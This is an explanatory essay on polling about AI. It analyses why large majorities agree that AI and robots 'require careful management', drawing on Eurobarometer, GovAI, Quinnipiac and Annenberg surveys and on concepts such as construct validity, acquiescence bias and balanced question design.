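# What it means when the public agrees that AI needs careful management

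## The question and the answers it gets

For more than a decade, pollsters in Europe, and later in the United States, have asked people how far they agree that robots, artificial intelligence (AI), or both are technologies that require careful management. Usually between eight and nine in ten agree, and few disagree. People can agree with such a broad statement for very different reasons. This calls for caution when press releases and policy arguments cite these figures, often as a sign that the public worries about AI or wants rules for it.

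The careful-management question is a well-documented example of a general statement about AI risk, one that mentions no policy, cost, actor or alternative. Researchers asked Americans the question again in 2023, and the European Commission asked Europeans again in 2024, so it has an unusually long record for a question about AI.

### From robots to guardrails

The statement originally covered only robots. In the 2012 round of the Eurobarometer, a long-running series of opinion surveys for European Union institutions, 91% of respondents agreed that robots require careful management. In 2014 the figure was 89%, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*. Juretzki, in *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics*, a set of European Commission slides, reported that 89% alongside the 70% who thought that robots steal people's jobs.

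The March 2017 round added AI to the statement, which then read, "Robots and artificial intelligence are technologies that require careful management." Respondents could totally agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree or totally disagree, and interviewers also recorded "don't know". Across the EU, 88% agreed and 7% disagreed.

A year later Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, political scientists at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), copied the question and its European answer options into a survey of 2,000 American adults to compare American and European opinion. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 82% of the Americans agreed and 6% disagreed.

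Zhang and Dafoe also ran a small experiment in their survey, showing each respondent one of three statements at random, about AI, robots, or both (full results are in GovAI's *Appendix B*). Agreement was 84% for "AI is a technology that requires careful management", 82% for robots, and just under 82% for the two together. On a scale from −2 (totally disagree) to 2 (totally agree), excluding people who did not know, the average answer was 1.49 for AI and 1.40 for robots. Gaps of that size would turn up by chance about one time in seven even if the choice of noun made no difference. Americans in 2018 therefore gave practically the same answer about robots as about AI, which is a first hint that the words "careful management" may have affected people's answers more than the technology named.

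Agreement was also broad across Europe, though it varied by country. Within the European Union, it was highest in the Netherlands and lowest in Romania. The percentages below come from GovAI's *Appendix C*, which lists the American answers from 2018 alongside the European answers from 2017.

| | Totally agree | Tend to agree | Tend to disagree | Totally disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
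| Netherlands | 74 | 22 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sweden | 75 | 18 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| European Union | 53 | 35 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| United States | 52 | 30 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Hungary | 45 | 35 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Romania | 42 | 33 | 12 | 5 | 8 |

Newer polls contain similar statements in different words. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University in Connecticut asked Americans how important it is that the United States establish guardrails for AI systems. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% answered "very important" and 17% "somewhat important", a total of 91%, while 7% thought it not so important or not important at all. This question is slightly more specific than the careful-management question because it names a country that should act. But a guardrail could be anything from a voluntary promise to a criminal law, and respondents heard nothing about who would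 build it or what it would cost. About a week later, Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a poll by AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which found that eight in ten Americans think their government should prioritise keeping AI under human control.

The 88% in 2017 and the 91% in 2026 come from different organisations that asked different publics different questions, so the two figures do not form a trend. In both polls, a very large majority agreed with a very broad statement.

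### How a poll produces such a figure

Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 American adults, a sample meant to represent all adults in the country, between September 24 and 27, 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Quinnipiac polls by telephone. In its notes on a survey of adults that May, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) described its method as random-digit dialling, in which the pollster generates telephone numbers at random so that people with unlisted numbers may also be called. Live interviewers call landlines and cell phones and conduct the interview in English or Spanish.

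For the European Commission and European Parliament's *Eurobarometer 87.1* (2017), interviewers visited people aged 15 and over in all 28 countries then in the European Union from March 18 to 27, using random selection at several stages. Other pollsters don't select people at random. For Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), a market research company surveyed 5,154 adults online and filled quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. This method is cheaper and allows a bigger sample, but the result depends on how well the quotas and later corrections make volunteers resemble people who never volunteer.

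Weighting is the main correction. Suppose women make up 51% of adults but only 40% of the people who answered. The pollster then counts each woman's answer as 1.28 answers and each man's as 0.82, so that both groups count in proportion to their share of the population. A survey of a whole continent needs a second set of weights for the size of each country. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel analysed the Eurobarometers of 2012, 2014 and 2017, whose country samples ranged from 500 people in Cyprus to 1,572 in Germany. Germany has about a hundred times as many inhabitants as Cyprus, so without weights Cypriot answers would count far too much in the European average. Weights can change a result a good deal, but in the American survey of 2018 they shifted no answer to the careful-management question by as much as two percentage points.

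Even a perfect random sample will miss the true figure slightly by chance, and the margin of error expresses how much. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is widest when opinion splits evenly. With 1,202 people and an even split, the formula gives 2.8 points, but the margin for the Quinnipiac poll is 3.5. The poll's margin is larger because weighting makes some answers count more than others, so the sample holds less information than its size suggests. Pollsters call this loss the design effect and multiply the simple margin by its square root. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for its own AI survey of 1,320 adults. Multiplying the simple margin of 2.7 points by the square root of 1.67, about 1.29, gives the centre's stated margin of roughly 3.5. The survey is therefore about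 as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people.

Pollsters normally state the margin of error for an even split, and the margin is narrower for a lopsided result. For Quinnipiac's 91%, it is about two points either way, so sampling error could not bring the figure down to 60%.

Finally, the careful-management question asks respondents to rate a statement on an agree-disagree scale with no middle option. Someone with a faint leaning or none has to pick a side or answer "don't know". In the same American survey, Zhang and Dafoe offered a middle answer when they asked whether people support or oppose the development of AI, and 28% chose it. The published figures don't show how many of those people would also have chosen a middle answer to the careful-management question if it had offered one.

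How a pollster treats "don't know" also changes the headline figure. Annenberg keeps such answers in the total, as did the comparison of Americans with Europeans, which put agreement in the United States at 82%, below every European Union country except Hungary and Romania. But 12% of Americans answered "don't know", compared with 5% of Europeans. Excluding them brings agreement to 93% in both groups, so Americans were no more inclined than Europeans to object to careful management. Americans may have answered "don't know" more often perhaps partly because they filled in a form on a screen, while Europeans spoke to an interviewer.

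### A sound sample and an open question

These methods are meant to make the sample resemble the public, and they seem to have worked well enough for the careful-management question. Agreement with statements of this type was above 80% in home interviews in Europe, in an online form in the United States and in telephone calls nine years after the first interviews, so an unusual sample is unlikely to explain the result.

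Careful sampling cannot ensure construct validity, which is the degree to which a question measures what it is said to measure. If Quinnipiac had surveyed every adult in the country, there would have been no margin of error, but it would still be unclear whether the people who wanted guardrails were frightened, well informed or merely agreeable.

In spring 2024, the European Commission again asked Europeans whether robots and AI require careful management, and 84% of the 26,415 people surveyed agreed. The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) prints the statement in full, with the same wording as before. In its press release, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission reported that the 84% wanted careful management "to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace", but the statement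 doesn't mention privacy, transparency or the workplace. The survey covered these in separate questions: 82% called it important to protect workers' privacy, and 75% wanted more transparency when employers use digital technologies in personnel decisions. The press office could have cited those findings instead of adding a purpose to people's answers about careful management.

### Agreement among people who disagree

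Zhang and Dafoe's respondents were divided over AI itself, with 41% supporting its development, 22% opposing it, 28% doing neither and 10% saying they did not know. Support was 57% among people with a four-year college degree and 29% among those with no more than a high school education. Yet only 6% of the whole sample disagreed that the technology requires careful management. Even if all of them had been supporters of AI, they would have made up about one supporter in seven, and if all had been opponents, roughly one opponent in four. Most people in both camps therefore either agreed or had no opinion.

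The European survey of 2024 shows the same thing in more detail. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether people should use robots and AI more widely outside the workplace, with 48% in favour and 43% against. 63% agreed that these technologies are good for society and 66% agreed that they steal people's jobs, so a sizeable group must have agreed with both. Three quarters of those aged 15 to 24 thought robots and AI good for society, compared with 54% of those aged 55 and over. The two age groups differed much less on the need for careful management, with 87% of the younger group and 83% of the older group agreeing.

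Countries differ in much the same way. Danes were the most likely in the EU to think robots and AI good for society, at 84%, and 94% of them wanted careful management. Agreement was also 94% in Luxembourg, where a majority opposed wider use outside the workplace. Romania, where the technology was far less popular than in Denmark, had the lowest agreement, at 67%. If the careful-management question simply measured hostility to AI, agreement should have been higher in Romania than in Denmark.

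Americans in 2026 fit the pattern, though they are more pessimistic. In the poll where 91% supported guardrails, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Most of the optimists must therefore have supported guardrails, as did most of the pessimists.

There are three ways to read such agreement. People may agree out of concern, because AI worries them and they want someone to keep it in check. They may agree out of awareness, because they have learned that AI exists, that it matters and that others think it risky, whether or not they are worried themselves. Or their agreement may be easy endorsement, because the statement is so mild and commits them to so little that they have no reason to refuse.

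## Three readings of agreement and how to tell them apart

Concern is a person's own worry about AI. It can show in how they feel, how likely they think AI is to do harm, or how much priority they give the subject. A person with awareness knows that AI matters and that people think it is risky, but may not be worried. Easy endorsement is agreement that takes no effort and commits the respondent to nothing.

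Ticking "totally agree" takes a worried person as little effort as anyone else, so an easy answer can still come from someone who is concerned about AI or aware of it. The easy-endorsement reading is therefore about why people agree. On this reading, they would agree whatever they knew or felt about AI.

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview published by GovAI, similarly separates what people think about something from how they feel about it and how they act. It found that the vast majority of survey questions about AI deal with thinking, which includes both knowledge and judgements, so researchers must often infer feelings from answers about beliefs. People can also know about AI without giving it much thought. Eileen Yam, who studies American opinion on science at the Pew Research Center, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that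 95% of American adults had heard at least a little about AI, but that the subject was not at the front of most people's minds.

Three invented respondents show how the readings differ. The first is a hospital pharmacist who uses AI every day to check prescriptions and expects it to save many lives. She follows the news about regulation and wants good rules because she thinks a scandal would set the technology back by years. She totally agrees that AI requires careful management, and she is aware but not worried.

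A warehouse worker might agree that AI needs careful management because his employer is testing a robot that picks orders and he is afraid for his job, even if he has never heard of AI regulation or of researchers who warn about AI. He knows that such machines exist, but he knows almost nothing of what other people say about AI's risks.

People can agree that AI needs careful management without having any views about AI. A roofer, for example, might agree because she thinks any powerful tool needs careful handling, and she would say the same of ladders. She answers honestly and with care, but the pollster learns nothing about AI in particular from her answer.

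A worried person can also disagree. Someone who wants a ban on AI may disagree because they find "careful management" far too weak, or because they believe nobody can manage the technology at all.

### From "91% agree" to "91% are concerned"

In early 2023, GovAI and its academic partners put the careful-management question to 13,350 people in the United States and ten European countries. In *Preliminary Survey Results*, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues reported that 91% agreed. A reader who concludes that 91% of the public is concerned about AI relies on four premises:

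1. The people surveyed resemble the public, so about 91% of the public would agree.
2. People who agree believe that AI requires careful management.
3. People who believe this expect AI to do serious harm if nobody manages it carefully.
4. People who expect such harm without careful management are worried about AI.

The sampling premise is fairly safe, because different survey methods have given similar results. It is less certain that everyone who agrees holds the belief, since some people agree with almost any statement and others make up an answer on the spot. But suppose that everyone meant what they said.

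Even if people believe that AI needs careful management, it doesn't follow that they expect serious harm. People say the same of household budgets and forests, and a badly managed forest may burn down or just produce poor timber. The pharmacist thinks careless use of AI would mainly waste a good opportunity.

Even people who expect serious harm from bad management may not be worried. Most air passengers would presumably agree that air traffic requires careful management, since planes would collide without it. They still board calmly because they trust the controllers.

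People's agreement that AI requires careful management also doesn't show that they are worried about it. Nearly everyone who is worried would plausibly agree, but many who agree may not be worried, just as nearly all professional basketball players are tall but few tall people play professionally.

Agreement doesn't prove awareness either. GovAI notes that in 2017 less than half of EU residents had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year, yet 88% agreed that robots and AI require careful management. Even if everyone who had come across AI in that year agreed, at least 38% of EU residents agreed without having done so. Some of them may have been thinking of robots, which the statement also mentioned.

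### What "requires careful management" leaves open

The statement leaves open who should manage AI. It could be the companies that develop it, the employers who buy it, the government or the people who use it. A chief executive who opposes every new law could fully agree with the statement and believe that her company already manages its AI carefully.

Careful management could mean anything from a user manual to a licence that a company must obtain before training a large model. People can also agree that AI needs careful management whether they are content with the current rules or think those rules are hopeless.

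The statement also leaves the harm unspecified, so respondents supply their own. The warehouse worker is thinking of his job, while someone else may think of faked videos, wrong diagnoses or machines that escape human control. Two people can therefore agree with the statement and want opposite policies.

People who report the results can also fill the gap, as the European Commission's press office did when it added privacy and transparency. Dreksler and colleagues were more cautious in 2023, writing that developers, policymakers and others "need to figure out what kind of management or regulation" would meet the demands of the public consensus. But if they still have to work out what those demands are, the public has not yet asked for anything very definite.

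Agreement does rule something out. As the same authors point out, the public doesn't seem to want AI companies to "move fast and break things", Facebook's former motto. But hardly anyone openly recommends careless management, so few respondents would have held that view anyway.

### Aware of what?

Dreksler and colleagues summed up their 2023 results by writing that Europeans and Americans are "increasingly aware of how important it is" to manage AI carefully. People can only be aware of something that is true, so nobody can be aware that the earth is flat, even if they believe it. By writing "aware", Dreksler and colleagues therefore assumed that AI does require careful management, and that people agree because they have come to see this.

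AI may well need careful management, but the evidence for that has to come from studying AI, because counting the people who believe it can't show that they are right. If a growing share of the public agreed that vaccines do more harm than good, no responsible pollster would write that people were increasingly aware of the harm vaccines do. The wording in the GovAI post's title, that the public "increasingly" agrees, is safer because people can agree on something false.

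The paper admits in a footnote that such a question "invites consent", and therefore puts more weight on the change over time than on the level. In the United States, agreement had risen by eight points since 2018, while "don't know" answers had fallen by six. People who had heard more about AI may have felt readier to answer, which would fit the awareness reading without showing that anyone had recognised a need for careful management. The share who totally agreed also rose, by 19 points to 71%, which either growing worry or firmer knowledge could explain.

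A year later, by contrast, the European Commission's survey found that agreement had fallen by four points since 2017 and disagreement had risen by five, to 12%. Agreement fell in 20 of the 27 member states. Yet Dreksler and colleagues' 2025 overview found that awareness and use of AI had been rising steadily. If agreement measured awareness that AI needs careful management, Europeans would have become less aware of that need while hearing more about AI.

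### Testing what a question measures

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with constructs, their term for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to check whether a test measures the construct it is meant to measure.

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" describes a hypothetical test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would take a failure harder. A researcher could check whether high scorers also strike their friends as tense, and whether scores are related to career aims. If scores are related to tenseness but not to career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

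Researchers can treat the careful-management question in the same way. If people agree out of concern, they should also show concern in other ways. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 American survey allows a rough check, because each respondent also rated five of 15 possible global risks. According to GovAI, respondents rated harmful consequences of AI among the less likely and less damaging risks. Yet 82% of the same sample agreed that AI, robots or both require careful management.

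This mismatch counts against the concern reading but doesn't refute it. Cronbach and Meehl warn that when two measures disagree, the fault could lie in either measure or in the theory behind them. The risk question covered only the next ten years, and GovAI suggests people may have been worried about a more distant future. In the same survey, 33% thought very advanced AI would be bad on balance or extremely bad, a sizeable minority but far short of 82%.

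Another check is to compare groups that ought to differ. Cronbach and Meehl mention a questionnaire about attitudes to the church, on which churchgoers scored differently from people who didn't attend. Comparing Denmark with Romania has already cast doubt on hostility to AI as the reason for agreement, and the European Commission's 2024 survey does the same for fear of job losses. Finland, Denmark and the Netherlands had the smallest shares of people who thought that robots and AI steal jobs (between 41% and 47%), yet at least 94% in each country agreed on careful management. In Portugal, 78% thought that robots and AI steal jobs, but only 77% agreed on careful management. National averages can't show why individuals agreed, and people may worry about things other than jobs, but fear of unemployment seems unlikely to be the main reason for agreement.

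Changes over time offer a similar check. Robohub reported that the share of Europeans with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014. If the careful-management question measured concern, agreement should have risen as views of robots became less positive, but it fell by two points.

A question can also fail because people answer it too much like they answer questions about other things. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) discuss a test of social intelligence whose parts correlated less with one another than with parts of a test of general mental alertness, so the results gave no reason to believe that social intelligence was a separate ability. They also point out that people respond to a question's form as well as its subject.

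This is why it matters that Zhang and Dafoe got almost the same answers about robots as about AI. But the two technologies are related, and some people may worry about both. A pollster could learn more by asking about something mundane, such as ladders or public libraries. If nine in ten people said that libraries require careful management, the same answer about AI would be little evidence of alarm.

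Researchers who combine several questions into a scale can also check whether the answers are correlated. HRI Scale Database's *General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (GAToRS)* (2024) lists the statement that robotics "needs to be closely monitored", which is close to the careful-management statement. The scale uses it to measure people's worries about robots, together with statements about lost jobs and less contact between humans. Carradore (2024), in *The General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (GAToRS)*, tested the scale on 302 Italians who work in health care, and the results favoured a version without the monitoring statement. Researchers usually drop a statement during testing because the answers to it don't fit well with the rest. The sample was small and not random, and the subject was robots rather than AI, but the result suggests that people can want a technology monitored without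 sharing the worries in the other statements.

Behaviour would be a stricter test, since concerned people should be more likely to write to a politician about AI, for instance, or to avoid certain products. But few people disagree with the careful-management statement. If 6% of a sample of 2,000 disagree, that leaves about 120 people to compare with everyone else, and any percentage for that group has a margin of error of up to nine points, even before weighting. Comparing people who totally agree with people who only tend to agree would be more practical.

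Researchers can also ask people what they had in mind when they answered. Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching how people arrive at their answers, and survey designers sometimes have respondents think aloud as they answer. But *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers with surveys about AI and found that 38 lacked feedback from participants at the design stage.

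### How much one answer can tell

Cronbach and Meehl thought validity was a matter of degree, and they wanted researchers to state how valid a test was. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, offers a way to do this for a single survey answer.

Suppose that 98% of concerned people agree that AI requires careful management, that 88% of unconcerned people agree too, and that everyone else disagrees. These percentages are illustrative, not survey results. Suppose also that, before hearing a person's answer, a pollster thinks there is a 50% chance that the person is concerned. If the person agrees, the chance becomes

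(0.98 × 0.5) / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53.

Suppose 490 of 500 concerned people agree, as do 440 of 500 unconcerned people. Before hearing an answer, the pollster would put the chance that a respondent is concerned at 50%. An "agree" raises it only to about 53%, because 490 of the 930 people who agree are concerned. A "disagree" lowers it to about 14%, because only ten of the 70 people who disagree are concerned. Disagreement is far more informative, but only 7% of people in the example disagree.

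The pollster learns so little from agreement because concerned people are only about 1.1 times as likely to agree as unconcerned people. If 70% of concerned people and 20% of unconcerned people said yes to a different question, far fewer people would say yes overall, but each yes would raise the chance that the respondent is concerned from 50% to about 78%.

By the same reasoning, total agreement is a poor guide to how many people are concerned. If 98% of concerned people and 88% of unconcerned people agree, total agreement reaches 91% when only 30% of the public is concerned. If 85% of unconcerned people agree instead, the same total implies that 46% of the public is concerned, and if 90% of them agree, about 13%. A small change in an assumption that is hard to check therefore changes the estimate a lot. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, because a survey can easily be off by a point,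 and with the original percentages one extra point of total agreement raises the estimate of concern by ten points.

We could infer roughly 91% concern from 91% agreement only if almost everyone who agrees is also concerned, but the pharmacist and the roofer both agree without being concerned.

### What each reading predicts

The 91% may well include many people like the pharmacist, many like the warehouse worker and many like the roofer. The mix could also change without anyone noticing. Suppose 30% of the public agree mainly out of concern, 30% mainly out of awareness and 31% because they see no reason to refuse. If a serious accident then moved 20 percentage points from the third group to the first, half of the public would agree mainly out of concern, but the total would still be 91%.

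A person can also have more than one reason for agreeing. The warehouse worker might have agreed even if he had never been afraid for his job, because the statement sounds sensible. Pollsters can still estimate which reasons matter most by asking further questions or by adding a drawback to the statement. If support for careful management drops by half when they add one, much of the original agreement was probably weak. But they can't assume that everyone who drops out is unconcerned, because a worried person may think that this particular drawback is too great or that the measure won't work.

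The table shows what surveys should find if one reason accounted for most of the agreement. A mixture would produce results somewhere in between.

| | Mostly concern | Mostly awareness | Mostly cheap endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worry** | Worried people agree more often and more strongly than calm people | Informed people agree about equally often, whether worried or calm | Worried and calm people agree about equally often |
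| **Knowledge** | Worried people agree even if they know little about AI | People who know more agree more; those who know little often answer "don't know" | People agree even if they know nothing about AI, and say much the same about other technologies |
| **Costs** | Most people accept a cost that seems reasonable given the harm they fear | People divide according to whether they think the measure is worth its cost | Support drops sharply once people have to give something up |
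| **Counterarguments** | Most people keep their view | Well-informed people change little, since they have often heard the arguments before | Many people switch when the opposing view sounds equally sensible |
| **Change over time** | Agreement rises after alarming events and falls when worry fades | Agreement rises as people learn about AI, "don't know" answers become rarer, and both level off | Agreement is high from the start and changes little unless the wording or survey method changes |

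## Acquiescence, careless answers and social desirability

All three readings assume that people who agree mean what they tell the pollster. But some people agree with almost any statement, some click through an online form without reading it, and some choose the answer that makes them look responsible. Others have no opinion until asked, though that has more to do with how much they know about AI. If there were enough of these people, a poll could show 91% agreement even if the public were divided over whether AI requires careful management at all.

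### Why some people agree with anything

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999), a review of how people answer questionnaires, describes a demonstration in which experimenters gave people the answers "agree" and "disagree" without any question, and told them to guess which answer the experimenter had in mind. People guessed "agree" much more often.

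Researchers have proposed three causes of acquiescence, and there is some evidence for each, according to Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*. Some people are polite by temperament and don't like to contradict anyone. Others assume that the interviewer or researcher believes the statement, and defer to someone who seems to have higher status or know more. Still others agree to save effort.

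Krosnick calls this last habit satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. To answer a question properly, people have to understand it, search their memory, form a judgement and match it to one of the available answers. People tend to look for reasons why a claim might be true before they look for reasons against it, so a tired respondent may find one reason to agree and stop. A reason to agree that "AI requires careful management" is easy to find, since almost anyone can think of something that could go wrong with a new technology. Satisficing is more likely when a question is difficult, or when the respondent finds such tasks hard or doesn't care much about the subject.

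Politeness and deference should matter most when an interviewer is present, so they could have raised agreement more in Europe's home interviews than in the 2018 American online survey. Respondents can save effort in either kind of survey, perhaps more easily online, where nobody is watching.

### How large the effect is

Researchers can measure acquiescence with a split-ballot experiment, in which a random half of the sample rates a statement and the other half rates its opposite. If everyone responds to the content, the share who agree with the statement should equal the share who disagree with its opposite.

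Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, two American survey researchers, tried this with opinions about crime. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports that in one half of the sample, 59.6% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness in the United States. The other half read the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and only 43.2% disagreed. A newspaper could therefore have reported that most Americans blame individuals or that most don't, depending on which half's answers it used.

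The 16-point gap in that experiment is larger than usual. Krosnick reports that across ten studies an average of 52% agreed with a statement while 42% disagreed with its opposite, the source of the common estimate of about ten points. He also looked at studies in which the same people rated both statements, such as "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing". Their two answers should be almost perfectly opposed, with a correlation close to −1, but the average across more than 40 studies was only −0.22. Acquiescence is one possible reason, but random mistakes also weaken a correlation.

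Schuman and Presser also compared an agree-disagree statement with a question that offered several views. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) describes the original test and a repeat in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. In 1974, 47% agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. When the question asked whether men were better suited, women were better suited or both were equally suited, only 33% chose men. In 1982 the figures were 37.7% and 24.4%, a gap of about 13 points, compared with 14 in 1974. The 1982 gap was 22 points among people with fewer than 12 years of education and four points among those with more than 12. Acquiescence may not explain the whole gap, however, since the longer question also reminded people that men and women might be equally suited.

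Gaps can be even wider on political questions. In a study published in 2023, Hill and Roberts wrote reversed versions of 53 statements and randomly showed people in the United States and China one version or the other. In all but one case, more people endorsed the original statement than rejected its reverse. Hill and Roberts (2025) corrected an error about education in that study in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, but the main result stands.

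Like the careful-management question, one of those statements proposes a mild rule that few people would openly oppose. In the American sample, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election they narrowly lose, but only 52% disagreed that candidates "need not" accept it. Some respondents may have misread the negative wording, but the 28-point gap shows that high agreement with a sensible-sounding rule can depend a good deal on its wording.

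### Questions without an "agree" answer

Acquiescence also makes it harder to tell people with different opinions apart. Saris and colleagues studied this in the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples in many countries. Respondents first said how often doctors discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, on a scale from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". About an hour later, one random group rated the statement that doctors "usually" do this, and another rated the statement that they "rarely" do.

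Saris and colleagues call the first kind of question item-specific, because its answers describe the very thing the researcher wants to measure. They then estimated the quality of each version, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in opinion. Quality is the product of two numbers:

quality = reliability × validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that isn't random error. Validity is the share of the remaining variation that comes from people's opinions rather than their reaction to the format. For the statement with "usually", the average reliability across 14 countries was 0.59 and the average validity 0.62, and multiplying them gives a quality of about 0.37. The item-specific version scored 0.74, and the statement with "rarely" scored 0.20. A question about whether doctors treat patients as equals gave similar results.

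Saris and colleagues found item-specific questions better in most of their comparisons, but not all. Most versions of a question about whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients had poor quality, and the item-specific one scored only 0.21, perhaps because patients can't know what a doctor hasn't told them. In another experiment, about people's own jobs, item-specific questions scored about 0.8 and statements that people rated as more or less true scored about 0.6, but the pattern was reversed in Belgium.

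Pollsters could ask how strictly AI should be managed, with answers from "not at all" to "very strictly". Some people may disagree that AI needs careful management because they want a ban, and others because they want no management at all. This question would also separate those two groups. Saris and colleagues describe the same problem with the statement "I am generally a happy person", which someone who is always happy may reject because "generally" is too weak.

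Quinnipiac asked how important guardrails were, which made its question item-specific already. Nobody could choose "agree" out of habit, yet support still reached 91%, so near-unanimity evidently doesn't depend on an agree-disagree scale. But the question covered only one side of the issue, and a respondent could save effort by calling anything important.

### Correcting the 91%

How much of the 91% agreement in 2023 could acquiescence explain? Suppose that a share *a* of the public agrees with any statement, and that everyone else answers sincerely. Let *t* be the share who would agree if everybody answered sincerely. Then

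observed agreement = *t* + *a*(1 − *t*).

Acquiescence can only add people who would otherwise have disagreed, which is why the formula multiplies *a* by (1 − *t*). Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (observed agreement − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

If 10% of people would agree with any statement, then (0.91 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 90%, of the rest sincerely agree with this one. Acquiescence of the usual size therefore adds only about one point. Even if half the public would agree with anything, 82% of the other half would sincerely agree.

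The crime experiment's gap of 16.4 points implies that 16.4% of respondents agreed with anything and that about 52% sincerely blamed individuals, so acquiescence added eight points. The same amount of acquiescence would add less than two points to sincere agreement that AI needs careful management, because so few people would otherwise disagree.

The last column of the table shows how many people would agree with a statement with the opposite meaning, such as "AI is a technology that does not require careful management". Every row is consistent with 91% agreement on the original statement.

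| Share who agree with anything | Sincere agreement that AI requires careful management | Agreement with the opposite statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 19% |
| 16% | 89% | 25% |
| 50% | 82% | 59% |
| 82% | 50% | 91% |

For sincere agreement to be as low as half among people who don't simply agree with everything, 82% of the public would have to agree with any statement, and 91% would then also agree that AI does not require careful management. No survey suggests that acquiescence is so common. YouGov asked whether the UK should leave the European Convention on Human Rights to gain more control over who enters the country, and 38% agreed while 41% disagreed, although YouGov regards the convention as a subject on which the average respondent has no strong view. At most 38% of that sample can have been people who agree with anything. That figure is too high, because some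 people sincerely want to leave, but even if it applied to the AI question, about 85% of the remaining respondents would sincerely agree.

These calculations assume that people who agree with anything hold the same mix of real opinions as everyone else. In the worst case, all of them would really disagree, and sincere agreement would be 91% minus *a*. That is still 81% if *a* is 10%, but only 41% if *a* is 50%. The 82% figure therefore depends heavily on this assumption, but the conclusion for ordinary levels of acquiescence does not.

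The formula also assumes that nobody disagrees with everything. If 5% of people did, and 10% agreed with everything, sincere agreement among the rest would be about 95%, higher than the raw figure. Hill and Roberts instead assume that acquiescence shifts the answers to both versions of a statement by the same amount, so they average the share who agree with the original and the share who reject its reverse. If 91% agreed that AI requires careful management and 81% rejected the opposite, they would estimate true agreement at 86%.

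By any of these methods, more than 80% of people still sincerely agree after allowing for about ten points of acquiescence, so acquiescence can inflate the result a little but can't explain it alone.

### The missing reversed statement

A pollster could replace these assumptions with a measurement by giving half the sample a reversed statement. If 19% agreed with it, acquiescence would be about ten points. If 59% agreed, pollsters would need to rethink most of what they have published about careful management.

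"AI needs no special management" sounds natural but isn't the exact opposite of the original statement, because someone who thinks AI needs the same careful management as any complex product may sincerely agree with both. Adding "does not" to the original gives an exact opposite, but hurried respondents may miss the "not" or get confused about what disagreeing means. A pollster could test both versions and compare the results.

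Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for the careful-management question, though there are many surveys about AI. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies. They warn that results depend heavily on how researchers frame a question, and list too little use of validated measures among the field's gaps. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment changed the technology in the statement but not its direction, so people who agree with any statement would have agreed with all three versions. Pollsters have also asked Americans whether they "agree" with or "support" a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but both versions are positively worded, so neither rules out acquiescence.

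### What a balanced question finds

A balanced question states opposing answers and asks which is closer to the respondent's view. Kalton and Schuman distinguish two kinds. Adding a token alternative, as in "Do you favour or oppose this law?", usually has little effect on the results. Describing a real alternative, as in "Do you favour this law or that one?", often changes them a lot, but partly because it raises new issues.

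The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 American adults from February 17 to March 20, 2026. It used a balanced question, asking whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% answered "too little", 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said "too little".

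Someone who is content with the current rules can agree that AI needs careful management and still tell Annenberg that regulation is about right, because the first question asks what AI needs and the second asked whether the government had done enough. The 26-point gap between the 91% who agreed with the statement and the 65% who told Annenberg "too little" therefore shouldn't be attributed to acquiescence. Adding the "about right" answers to the "too little" answers gives 91% who did not think the government had gone too far. The match with the 91% in other polls is a coincidence, but Annenberg's balanced question drew about as little outright opposition as the one-sided ones.

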